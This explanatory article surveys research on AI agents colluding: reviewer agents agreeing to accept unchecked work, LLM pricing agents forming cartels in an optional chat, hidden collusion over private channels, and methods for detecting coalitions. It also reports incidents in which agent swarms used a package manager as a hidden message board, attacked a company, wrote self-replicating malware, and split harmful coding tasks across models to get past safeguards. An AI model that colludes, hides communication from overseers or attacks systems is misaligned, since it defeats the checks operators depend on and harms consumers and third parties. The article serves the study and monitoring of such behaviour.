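# Coalitions and collusion among AI agents, and why they are hard to stop

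## What coalitions, collusion and collective drift are

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools and a memory, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It might search a code base, edit a file, run a test and read the result before choosing its next step. Agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's actions affect the results of the others. Companies build such systems for jobs that split into parts, so that one agent writes software while another looks for faults in it. Agents with different owners can also form a system that nobody planned, such as when they meet in an online market. A swarm is a large multi-agent system, with dozens to thousands of agents and no fixed hierarchy.

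In some of these systems, small or large groups of agents begin to act together against the task or the rules, though nobody told them to. Researchers want to know what makes this behavior form and last, and what removes it.

Agents influence one another most obviously through messages, but those that share files or memory also read what the others have left there. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts an extreme case that OpenAI described in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and used filenames inside a package manager (a store of software components) as a hidden message board. Agents are also influenced by each other's actions, and one agent in that swarm gave "peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) points out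 that prices and quantities in a market can work as signals between sellers who exchange no messages. A common reward can also lead agents to behave the same way even when none of them sees the others.

### Two agents that check each other's work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents review each other's work in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed earlier the same year. The agents, Alice and Bob, each check a Python function against its specification and record whether it has a bug. Each then accepts or rejects the other's finding. The rule permits a reviewer to accept only after seeing the complete raw log of the other's work, which records every tool call. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and the agents have only two rounds of messages of 200 characters each, so rejection is the only verdict the rule permits. But a verdict earns ten points if it correctly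 reflects whether the partner did the job properly, and in practice accepting usually earns those points.

Without the length limit, this is ordinary teamwork. Alice sends the log, Bob sees from it that a test never ran, and he sends the work back. The two agents are a coalition in the neutral sense because they coordinate their choices. Their coordination serves the operator, who wants work that another agent has really checked.

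With the limit in place, the pair may collude. Collusion is coordination that serves the members of a coalition, or their scores, at the expense of the task, the rules or outsiders. Each agent in Cahyono's game had instructions to maximise its reward while complying with the rule. One agent running a Gemini model nevertheless engaged in explicit collusion when it proposed to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

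Tacit collusion produces the same result without a proposal. Alice passes a summary, Bob notices and passes the next one, and after a few rounds neither insists on a log. Cahyono studied 45 pairs that had accepted each other's work at least twice, and only nine of them had begun with an explicit agreement. In the other 36, Cahyono attributes the start to one agent privately relaxing the rule. It is hard to say how many of those 36 are tacit collusion in the strict sense. The game rewards each correct verdict separately, so accepting can benefit an agent whether or not its partner does the same, and two agents might develop the same habit without reacting to each other.

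Collective drift is this sort of parallel movement on a larger scale: many agents shift gradually in the same direction, away from what their operator intended. For example, three hundred reviewers might all run the same model and never meet. Each finds that the log is too long to fit, accepts a good summary instead, then does so again, and after a month hardly any of them reads the logs. There is no coalition to break up, because the reviewers never coordinated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small demonstration of how a system can move without a common plan. GPT-3.5, by now an old model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered the same ten factual questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although no step was meant to introduce errors.

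### Why the same act can be teamwork or collusion

Whether Alice and Bob are working as a team or colluding depends on the intended objective, meaning what the operator wants the whole system to achieve. In one control experiment, Cahyono took pairs that had not yet begun to accept each other's work and changed the rule so that a summary was enough, while keeping the channel as narrow as before. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances. Anyone who saw only the messages and verdicts would have had trouble telling these pairs from the colluding ones, but these agents were following the rule.

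*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as a group of at least two agents steering a cooperative system towards outcomes that depart from its designer's objective, and uses the loss against that objective as a measure. The paper also shows that the wording of a message may reveal little about whether agents are colluding. In one test, agents share out chores at a school, and two of them have a private channel that the others cannot see. One writes to the other, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The paper gives this as an example of unprompted collusion, though it describes the language as fairly benign. In a channel open to everyone, the message would pass for sensible planning. Whether the pair did any harm depends on whether their plan left the rest of the group worse off.

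Older definitions require more than a departure from the objective. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) say the common definition has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) keeps the secrecy requirement. According to Rose and colleagues, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues drop both secrecy and intention in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, because the harm is the same without them and because they do not want to assume that an artificial system intends anything. Under their definition, a group colludes if every colluder gains and every victim loses compared with some other way of playing the same game.

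Rose and colleagues think this still relies on intention. It assumes that each agent has a known and consistent utility, a number for how much it values each outcome, and it is not clear that language models have one. They prefer to look at actions alone, and say that agents collude when they have communicated and then all take actions that an outside party, such as the operator, classes as harmful. Communication includes contact through intermediaries and simply observing what others did earlier. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the communication caused the actions. But testing this means rerunning the episode with a message removed, which is often impossible, so they settle for a correlation.

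The example of Alice and Bob gives some reason to leave secrecy out of the definition. The Gemini agent made its proposal in the ordinary chat, where anyone with the transcript could read it, and the rule was still undermined. Requiring communication is useful, though, because it keeps the three hundred isolated reviewers from counting as a conspiracy. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* uses a looser definition, which covers any agent that fails to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. That definition suits reviewers, but it would count a single lenient reviewer as colluding with a partner that never cooperated.

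In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem, and they expect the boundary to differ between settings. Detecting misconduct in a market requires knowing how honest competitors would behave there, which may be unknown for new uses of AI. If a monitor punishes coordination too readily, agents may stop helping one another with legitimate work. Collusion is even harder to identify among similar agents, because models with the same training data can make the same choices without coordinating.

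The operator's intention may also be unclear. Alice and Bob have a rule that requires logs, a channel that cannot carry them and a reward that favours acceptance. Cahyono regards their first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow. People disagree about whether such behaviour reflects badly on the models or on the design of the task.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

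Hammond and colleagues classify failures of multi-agent systems by whether the operator wants the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective and should cooperate but fail to. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both copies drove competently and had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Among reviewers, the equivalent would be Alice sending the end of a log when Bob needs the beginning.

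In conflict, agents have different but not wholly opposed objectives, and they fail to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Anderson describes a case in which Anthropic put several Claude agents into one code base and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

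In collusion, the agents cooperate successfully, but the operator or society would rather they did not. Markets are the classic setting. A study by Assad and colleagues found that when German petrol stations took up pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of collusion by algorithm. They also apply the term to agents with complementary interests, which have no rivalry to overcome, if their particular way of cooperating is unwanted. Such agents are "jointly misaligned". Alice and Bob are an example, because nothing in their game sets one against the other. This broader definition matters for safety work because many schemes for controlling AI have one model check or attack another, and they depend on the two not cooperating.

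Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Better communication would have helped the two drivers, but it would also give agents that want to collude a way to coordinate. Anderson expects developers to face this trade-off repeatedly as they train more agents in groups, because agents that readily defer to a group make good subordinates but are also easy to recruit.

Drift doesn't fit any of the three categories, because each is defined by the agents' objectives and drift can happen whatever those are. Hammond and colleagues classify failures that come from weakness or error, rather than from the competent pursuit of a goal, separately as risk factors. Drift fits best with the factor they call network effects, which includes mistakes that grow as they pass from agent to agent, as in the rewritten news articles, and correlated failures of agents that share an underlying model. Drift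 may still lead to collusion. If the three hundred reviewers came into contact, and each began to pass summaries because it could count on the others to do the same, their drift would become tacit collusion. Until then, closing the channels between them would not make them less lenient, because their leniency did not come from communicating with each other.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Researchers often call collusion among agents "emergent", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Sometimes it means only that nobody asked for the behaviour, as when Rose and colleagues contrast emergent with instructed collusion. Nakamura and colleagues define this idea more exactly as "unprompted collusion", in which the agents' instructions give weight only to the common task but their behaviour gives some weight to another goal.

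In the study of complex systems, an emergent property is one that a group has but none of its members has alone. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) relies on this meaning when it lists collusion and cascading failures among dangers that safety tests on single agents cannot predict.

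A behaviour can be emergent in one sense and not in the other. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues, who split harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Alone, the models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, and together they did so 43% of the time. A human adversary directs such an attack from start to finish, so it is instructed, but tests on either model alone would have given little warning of it. Lenient reviewing may be the reverse case. Nobody instructs the agents to accept summaries, yet in some of Cahyono's runs one agent kept accepting them when paired with a new partner that always refused. A test with one agent and a scripted partner might well have caught this behaviour.

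Anderson doubts that such tests would be enough. Even if an examiner could get a single agent to show the same bad behaviour, the result would not show how a swarm of agents would develop or what it could do. In August 2026, Anderson found that the safety documents developers publish with their models included hardly any tests of agents in groups.

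## How collusion is measured

Researchers who test groups of agents need a way to decide whether the agents colluded. They can look at what the agents wrote and what they did, but either can mislead on its own.

### Why messages and actions both mislead

Colluders can keep their goal out of their messages. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option, but in 1,000 of the discussions some members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1% of the discussions without collusion, even a detector given every member's public position in every round caught only 5%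 of the attempts.

Votes identify successful collusion almost perfectly, but only after the group has made the wrong decision. They also don't show whether anyone coordinated. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same secret instructions but told them that nobody else had them, these agents voted for the target in 43% of discussions, compared with 41% for real colluders.

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as an improvised message board, where they passed each other answers to timed research questions. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, looked for coordination in the timing of their edits. Murtuza counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, and compared this with the number expected if the agents' names were randomly shuffled. Different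 agents made 88.55% of the pairs, significantly less than expected by chance. The main pattern was single agents making several edits in a row.

Nearly a third of the edits (4,320) contain words the agents used to pass on information, such as "relay" and "cohort". Judged only by timing, the agents would have seemed to work alone. Murtuza could use the messages only after learning this vocabulary, because a first search for ordinary words like "message" and "reply" had found just 33 edits.

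An early version of the timing test had also given the opposite answer. It discarded any pair that came from just one agent before shuffling the names, which guaranteed the real data the highest possible score and made the result look like highly significant coordination. Measuring collusion reliably requires an accurate estimate of what the agents would have done without colluding.

### Colosseum's definitions

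Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to record agents' messages and actions together, in tasks where a researcher can calculate how much harm collusion does. In one task, agents play software engineers who discuss a list of jobs and then each claim one. Their joint score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed, and falls when a job goes to an agent with the wrong skills or when two agents claim the same job. In another task, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate provisioner agent distributes supplies. In a third, agents arrange meetings.

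All three are distributed constraint optimisation problems. Each agent controls some of the choices, and all the agents are supposed to maximise a joint score, F_n, which is the sum of smaller rewards that each depend on a few of those choices. A researcher can recalculate F_n for any combination of choices, and so can find what the score would have been if two agents had chosen differently, without running the agents again. The framework also treats the agents' choices as a single step, so the researcher doesn't have to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a bad result.

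A coalition may have a hidden objective, F_c, such as the sum of its own members' rewards. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition Δ-collusive if its choices reduce the joint score by at least Δ:

F_n(best outcome) − F_n(coalition's choices with the others' usual choices) ≥ Δ

If the best joint score is 10 and the coalition's choices bring it down to 7, Δ is 3. In practice, even honest agents may not be able to reach the best outcome, so Nakamura and colleagues compare against what the same system does without collusion. This matters because two clumsy agents can also lose three points without colluding, and Δ would also be 3.

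Agents may also care about both objectives at once. The weight λ expresses how much the hidden one counts:

F_λ = (1 − λ) × F_n + λ × F_c

At λ = 0 the agent pursues only the common task, and at λ = 1 only the coalition's goal. Suppose the outcome with a joint score of 10 is worth 2 to the coalition, and the outcome with a joint score of 7 is worth 5. An agent then values the first outcome at 10 − 8λ and the second at 7 − 2λ, so it prefers the second when λ is above one half. For language models, λ is an auditor's description, not a number the models calculate. The weight implied by the agents' instructions can differ from the weight implied by their behaviour, as it does in unprompted collusion.

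The joint score does not show who gained from the collusion. To measure that, Nakamura and colleagues use regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have had by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' mean regret minus the members' mean regret. If the outsiders have a mean regret of 2 and the members 0.5, the advantage is 1.5, so the members ended up closer to their best available choices. These regrets need not add up to the three points that the group lost, because each is calculated by changing only one agent's choice.

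The two measures can disagree. If two agents take the easiest jobs and the others still finish the rest, the pair may have an advantage even though the joint score has hardly changed. If two agents sabotage the work and do worse themselves as a result, Δ can be large and their advantage negative. Both measures depend on knowing what the operator wants. Markets often have no common objective, so researchers compare market prices with those they would expect under competition.

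To measure collusion in the messages, Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations from 0 to 5 and averaged its ratings over three versions of the question. To check these ratings, they asked three people to rate 36 of the conversations. GPT-5.4 agreed with the consensus of two people about as well as the third person did, though 36 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The people agreed with each other fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had tried to persuade, deceive or manipulate others.

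### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents in a team a private channel. They did not hint that the two should collude, and they described the private channel in the same way as the public one. To see what changed, they had each of nineteen models play the same ten versions of the task with and without the private channel.

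With a private channel, the pair's coalition advantage rose in eleven of the nineteen models, but the judge's rating of the messages rose by at least one point in only two. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its joint reward, fifteen models passed each of these thresholds. They conclude that a private channel on its own tends to produce hidden collusion, in which the agents' actions favour the coalition but their messages look innocent.

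The figure of eleven models out of nineteen is weaker evidence than it seems, because any increase in advantage counts, however small. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show an increase by chance, and eleven or more would do so about one time in three. The threshold for messages is much stricter, so comparing the two percentages exaggerates how much of the collusion is hidden.

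The significance tests in the paper's appendix support the opposite conclusion. Averaged over all models, the judge's rating rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could well be zero or negative. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion in the appendix as mainly attempted collusion, visible in communication, which is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on hidden collusion elsewhere.

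Even the rise in the judge's rating is modest. On the simplest version of the scale, 1 means very weak hints of collusion and 2 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation". A smaller judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower ratings, which made the effect less prominent.

Some individual models may still collude in their actions. Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task and found that the private channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they chose this model because its advantage was already high in the first experiment, and they call the result exploratory.

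It is also unclear which feature of the private channel has an effect. The channel is secret, but it also lets two agents communicate more than the rest of the team can. The extra messages may help the pair divide up work better between themselves, even if everyone can read them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two explanations. Giving the same pair an extra channel that the whole team could read would help separate them.

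### Collusion on paper and powerful agents

Agents can also plan to collude and then fail to do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In one test, they told two agents running Kimi K2 to act as a coalition, and the pair gained little. Letting the pair choose jobs first, before the other agents could take the good ones, did not help much. Better choices were open to them, so they seem to have lacked the skill to carry out their plan. Telling the coalition simply to maximise its joint reward gave it a larger advantage than encouraging it to deceive and manipulate the others.

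A coalition's success depends heavily on what its members control. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to enrich themselves without lowering the joint score. When the coalition included the provisioner, the whole system's regret was 0.04 to 0.09 (0 is the best possible result), which matched an honest team's. The coalition's own regret was also low, at 0.02 to 0.08. Coalitions of departments alone followed the same instructions but had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32, because they had fewer ways to help themselves. An operator who watched only the overall result would have missed the coalitions that were best at colluding.

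The provisioner also made sabotage more effective. When coalitions set out to harm the hospital regardless of the consequences, those that included the provisioner raised the system's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 for those made up only of departments.

Messages can strongly affect what agents believe but have less effect on outcomes. In the meeting task, several colluders repeated a false claim that one participant was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but the joint score often changed much less. When colluders in the software task tried to talk others out of good jobs, advice that sounded helpful worked most reliably. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes more than doubled the colluders' own regret, because both of them went for the same job. Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies, auditing the private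 channel and checking claims against a shared record, and both reduced the problem.

### Information that only a group has

To use Colosseum, a researcher must know the intended objective and which agents might form the coalition. Other methods search for the group structure itself. One of them, information decomposition, tests whether a group of agents carries information that none of its members carries alone.

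The method starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the actions of two agents, X₁ and X₂, together provide information about an outcome Y. Information decomposition splits the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information about a variable Y is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin and Y is whether the two coins match. Y can't be predicted from one coin better than by chance, but the two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. If the second agent instead copies the first agent's coin and Y is how that coin landed, either agent's coin is enough to determine Y, so the whole bit is redundant.

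*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a system emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This would give a precise test for emergence as a property of the whole group, but researchers would still have to choose a definition of redundancy. With two agents, the data fix only the total information and what each agent provides alone. These three quantities are not enough to determine the four parts of the decomposition, which are redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each agent. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions.

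In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the method to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing, and they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the sum overshoots and then undershoots the target. To hit most targets, some agents have to adjust differently from others.

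Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as an engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and asked each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl then measured the synergy in what two agents' current guesses revealed about their next ones. Separately, Riedl tested whether the group's total error predicted the next error better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses did. To allow for chance, Riedl compared each result with results from shuffled versions of the same data.

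About 32% of the groups passed the test on pairs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Only 3.5% passed the test on total error, no more than expected by chance, although the results were significant when Riedl pooled all the groups. Giving the agents personas made them differ from each other more consistently, and asking them to think about others strengthened this effect. The specific personas did not seem to matter.

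Asking agents to think about others also made the groups more coordinated. The guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only with this prompt. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best two among them, so Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with a common signal rather than to a more complex arrangement.

How much synergy the prompt to think about others produced depends on the baseline. Only 18% of the groups given this prompt passed the test on pairs, compared with 37% for the plain prompt and 44% for personas alone. Riedl also ran a stricter version of the test, which divided the guesses more finely and subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that always guess the midpoint. Only the groups asked to think about others passed it.

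None of this made the groups significantly more successful at the game. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the idea that a team needs a shared direction as well as different roles. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed signs of synergy, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the game.

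In the study of collusion, the method is mainly useful for distinguishing a group with complementary roles from a crowd of similar agents. Copies of one model that react identically provide only redundant information. The method can therefore miss collusion. If several sellers raise their prices in step, their actions are also redundant, so a test for synergy cannot distinguish the cartel from identical programs acting independently.

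Measuring synergy also doesn't show whether coordination is harmful. Riedl's agents were doing what their operator wanted, but two colluders who divided up the roles in a fraud could produce the same pattern. The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so fast with the number of agents that the calculation is intractable for six or more, so Riedl measured synergy only in pairs. Riedl and Rosas also point out that the theory does not determine what to count as a part, which outcome to predict or over what period.

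### Finding coalitions in hidden states

Another approach is to examine the agents' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes while it processes its input. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) use these to identify which agents belong to the same coalition, without knowing the coalitions in advance.

The method records the agents' hidden states many times and estimates the mutual information between every pair of agents. These estimates form a network in which a strong link means that one agent's hidden state reveals a lot about another's. The method then splits the network in two where the links it has to cut have the lowest total strength. For example, four agents, A, B, C and D, might have links of 0.9 between A and B and between C and D, and links of 0.1 between all other pairs. Separating A and B from C and D cuts four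 weak links, with a total of 0.4. Separating A and C from B and D cuts two strong links and two weak ones, with a total of 2.0. The first total is much lower, so A and B form one candidate coalition and C and D the other. The method also penalises very lopsided splits, because without a penalty it would tend to split off a single agent. It can divide each half again to find smaller groups.

Berg and colleagues tested this on twelve small networks in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The networks learned to choose the same action as their group and their partner. The first cut did not split any group in four of five runs, and further cuts separated the networks into the six pairs every time. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards dipped briefly and then returned to normal, but the cuts matched the new groups in all five runs.

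As a control, Berg and colleagues tested agents that merely act alike. They trained twelve agents separately, each to copy a fixed rule that it shared with three others. Agents with the same rule gave the same answer 98.4% of the time, and standard methods that sort agents by their behaviour reported three coalitions. The agents' hidden states showed no such groups when each agent received its own random inputs, but they did show the three groups when all the agents received the same inputs.

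This makes the control less convincing. Agents that receive unrelated inputs and exchange nothing will have nearly unrelated hidden states however they were trained, so the method might miss even a real coalition under these conditions. In the main experiment, members of a group shared part of their input, and the cuts may have reflected that input rather than anything the agents had learned about each other. Berg and colleagues warn that mutual information cannot distinguish direct interaction from a common input. This is a serious limitation for language models, because agents in one system often share a prompt and a set of documents.

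Their test on a language model is even further from real collusion. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, short texts about four people and treated the hidden states at the four names as agents. When the text described two teams, the cut separated them in all five runs, even when the text only implied the teams by saying who worked with whom. When the text called two people a team but described them as working with others, the cut followed the label. This shows how one model represents a description of teams, but not whether the method would find a coalition among several models that talk to each other. Berg and colleagues suggest using the method to select cases for closer inspection, not as proof of collusion or intent.

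Hidden states can also reflect what an agent has been told rather than what it has decided. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with a different method, a small classifier trained to recognise colluders from their hidden states. They added agents that received the secret instructions but refused to follow them. A classifier trained as Rose and colleagues had proposed was no better than chance at telling these agents from colluders. Mohsin and Rahman's own classifier told them apart perfectly, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance) when they removed the instructions from the agents' context.

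They then gave a set of agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to collude. A classifier trained on these choices scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers, again with the instructions removed. The decision to collude seems to leave its own trace, but a much fainter one than the instruction does.

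## How repeated rewards lead agents to collude

The most obvious motive for collusion is profit. Sellers that compete for the same customers all earn more if they keep prices high, but each could earn even more by undercutting the others. If they compete only once, undercutting is the better choice, so prices fall. When they compete repeatedly, a seller that cuts its price today may lose the benefit of high prices in every later round. The risk of that loss can keep prices high even when the sellers have never agreed on anything.

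### When undercutting stops paying

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it attracts most of the customers and earns 15 that round. If both charge the competitive price, each earns 6. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

Suppose both sellers follow a strategy called grim trigger. Each charges the high price until either one deviates, then charges the competitive price forever. Whether this keeps prices high depends on how much the sellers value future profits. The discount factor, δ, is what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth now. A seller with δ = 0 cares only about the current round, and one with δ close to 1 cares almost as much about the next round.

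A seller that sticks to the high price earns 10 in every round, which is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts now earns 15 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Sticking to the high price is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so the condition is

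δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) = 5/9

At δ = 0.5, keeping the high price is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21, so the seller undercuts. At δ = 0.6, keeping the high price is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 24, so the seller keeps it. Keeping the high price has to be worth more than undercutting for both sellers, because either can end the arrangement.

The sellers don't have to promise to carry out the punishment, because once a seller expects the other to charge the competitive price, its best reply is to charge that price too. But the threat of punishment sustains collusion only if the sellers don't know which round is the last. If they both know, nothing deters them from undercutting in that round. They then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

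The condition shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't show that agents will reach them. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many arrangements in between. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes one way sellers can move from low prices to high ones. They start at the competitive price and raise it in small steps, under the threat of returning to the competitive price if one of them deviates.

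### From Q-learning to language models

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices on their own. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the profit from each possible price in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations. An agent usually chose the price with the highest estimated profit, sometimes tried a random one, and updated its estimates as profits came in. The random trials became rarer until they stopped.

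*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. In this market the competitive price is about $1.47, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is about $1.92. On average the pairs settled two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a round, the other nearly always cut its price too, and in 98% of pairs both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern and interpreted it as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

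Q-learning agents need a long training period, which made many economists doubt that firms would use them. Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the "profit" version, they told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. In the "undercutting" version, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

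Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were significantly higher with the profit version, and the pair's total profit came close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in the models.

However, the level of collusion depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt but in only 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was below that level.

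Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that their agents feared retaliation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose slightly, by about four cents, or 5% of a monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

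The agents' reactions to each other were also mild, far weaker than a grim trigger. A ten-cent cut by one agent was followed in the next round by a cut from the other of about one cent with the profit version and about a fifth of a cent with the undercutting version.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms run by LLM agents, which decided how much of each of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of its cheaper good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Perfect collusion would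 have reduced it to about 67%.

Some specialisation is efficient when costs differ, but under competition, for each good, the cheaper producer would have made only about 64%. GPT-4.1 agents also colluded when the costs were 49 and 50, so efficiency can't be the whole explanation. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted production at consumers' expense.

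The firms never returned to a market they had left, even though doing so would have raised their profits at first. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. The agents may instead never have seriously considered going back, because their market data covered only the last 15 rounds and would soon have shown no sales there.

### Cartels in an optional chat

The wording of the prompt also affects how agents bid in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. The agents' average profit was 0.6% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that higher bids win more often, and 11.5% when it stressed that lower bids bring more profit.

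Those two agents could communicate only through their bids. In another series of auctions, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, could also chat. In each of eight rounds, they submitted sealed prices, and each matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their prices. The prompts explained how to send public and private messages but did not suggest a use for them, and the agents were allowed to stay silent.

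Agents built on thirteen models used the chat to form cartels. Sellers proposed minimum prices, urged each other not to undercut, and took turns winning the best trades. One Grok 4 agent told another seller to sit out when a trade would not be profitable. OpenAI's o3 then scored the logs from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

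A chat makes it much easier to start colluding. A seller that can signal only through its prices has to raise its own first and lose customers while it waits for the others to follow. In a chat, it can propose a price without losing customers. Blocking messages between sellers did not stop collusion, because some sellers privately agreed on a bid and an offer with buyers in advance to shut out their rivals. Fish and colleagues mention a similar result from the company Andon Labs, whose agents also colluded through the communication channels available to them.

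The prompt explains part of this behaviour. It gave each agent the single goal of maximising its total profit, and described the agent as only an execution algorithm, while another system handled risk checks and wider strategy. It contained no rule against coordinating prices. An agent that followed these instructions exactly had a good reason to join a cartel and hardly any reason not to. The auctions are therefore a borderline case of unprompted collusion, because nobody asked for cartels but a goal of pure profit already conflicts with the purpose of a competitive market.

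Grok 4 colluded about four times as often as Grok 3 Beta under the same instructions, so some of the difference must come from the models. The scores do not separate willingness to collude from skill at it. They also depend on one model's reading of the logs, and they do not measure how far the cartels raised prices.

### Which differences between agents break collusion

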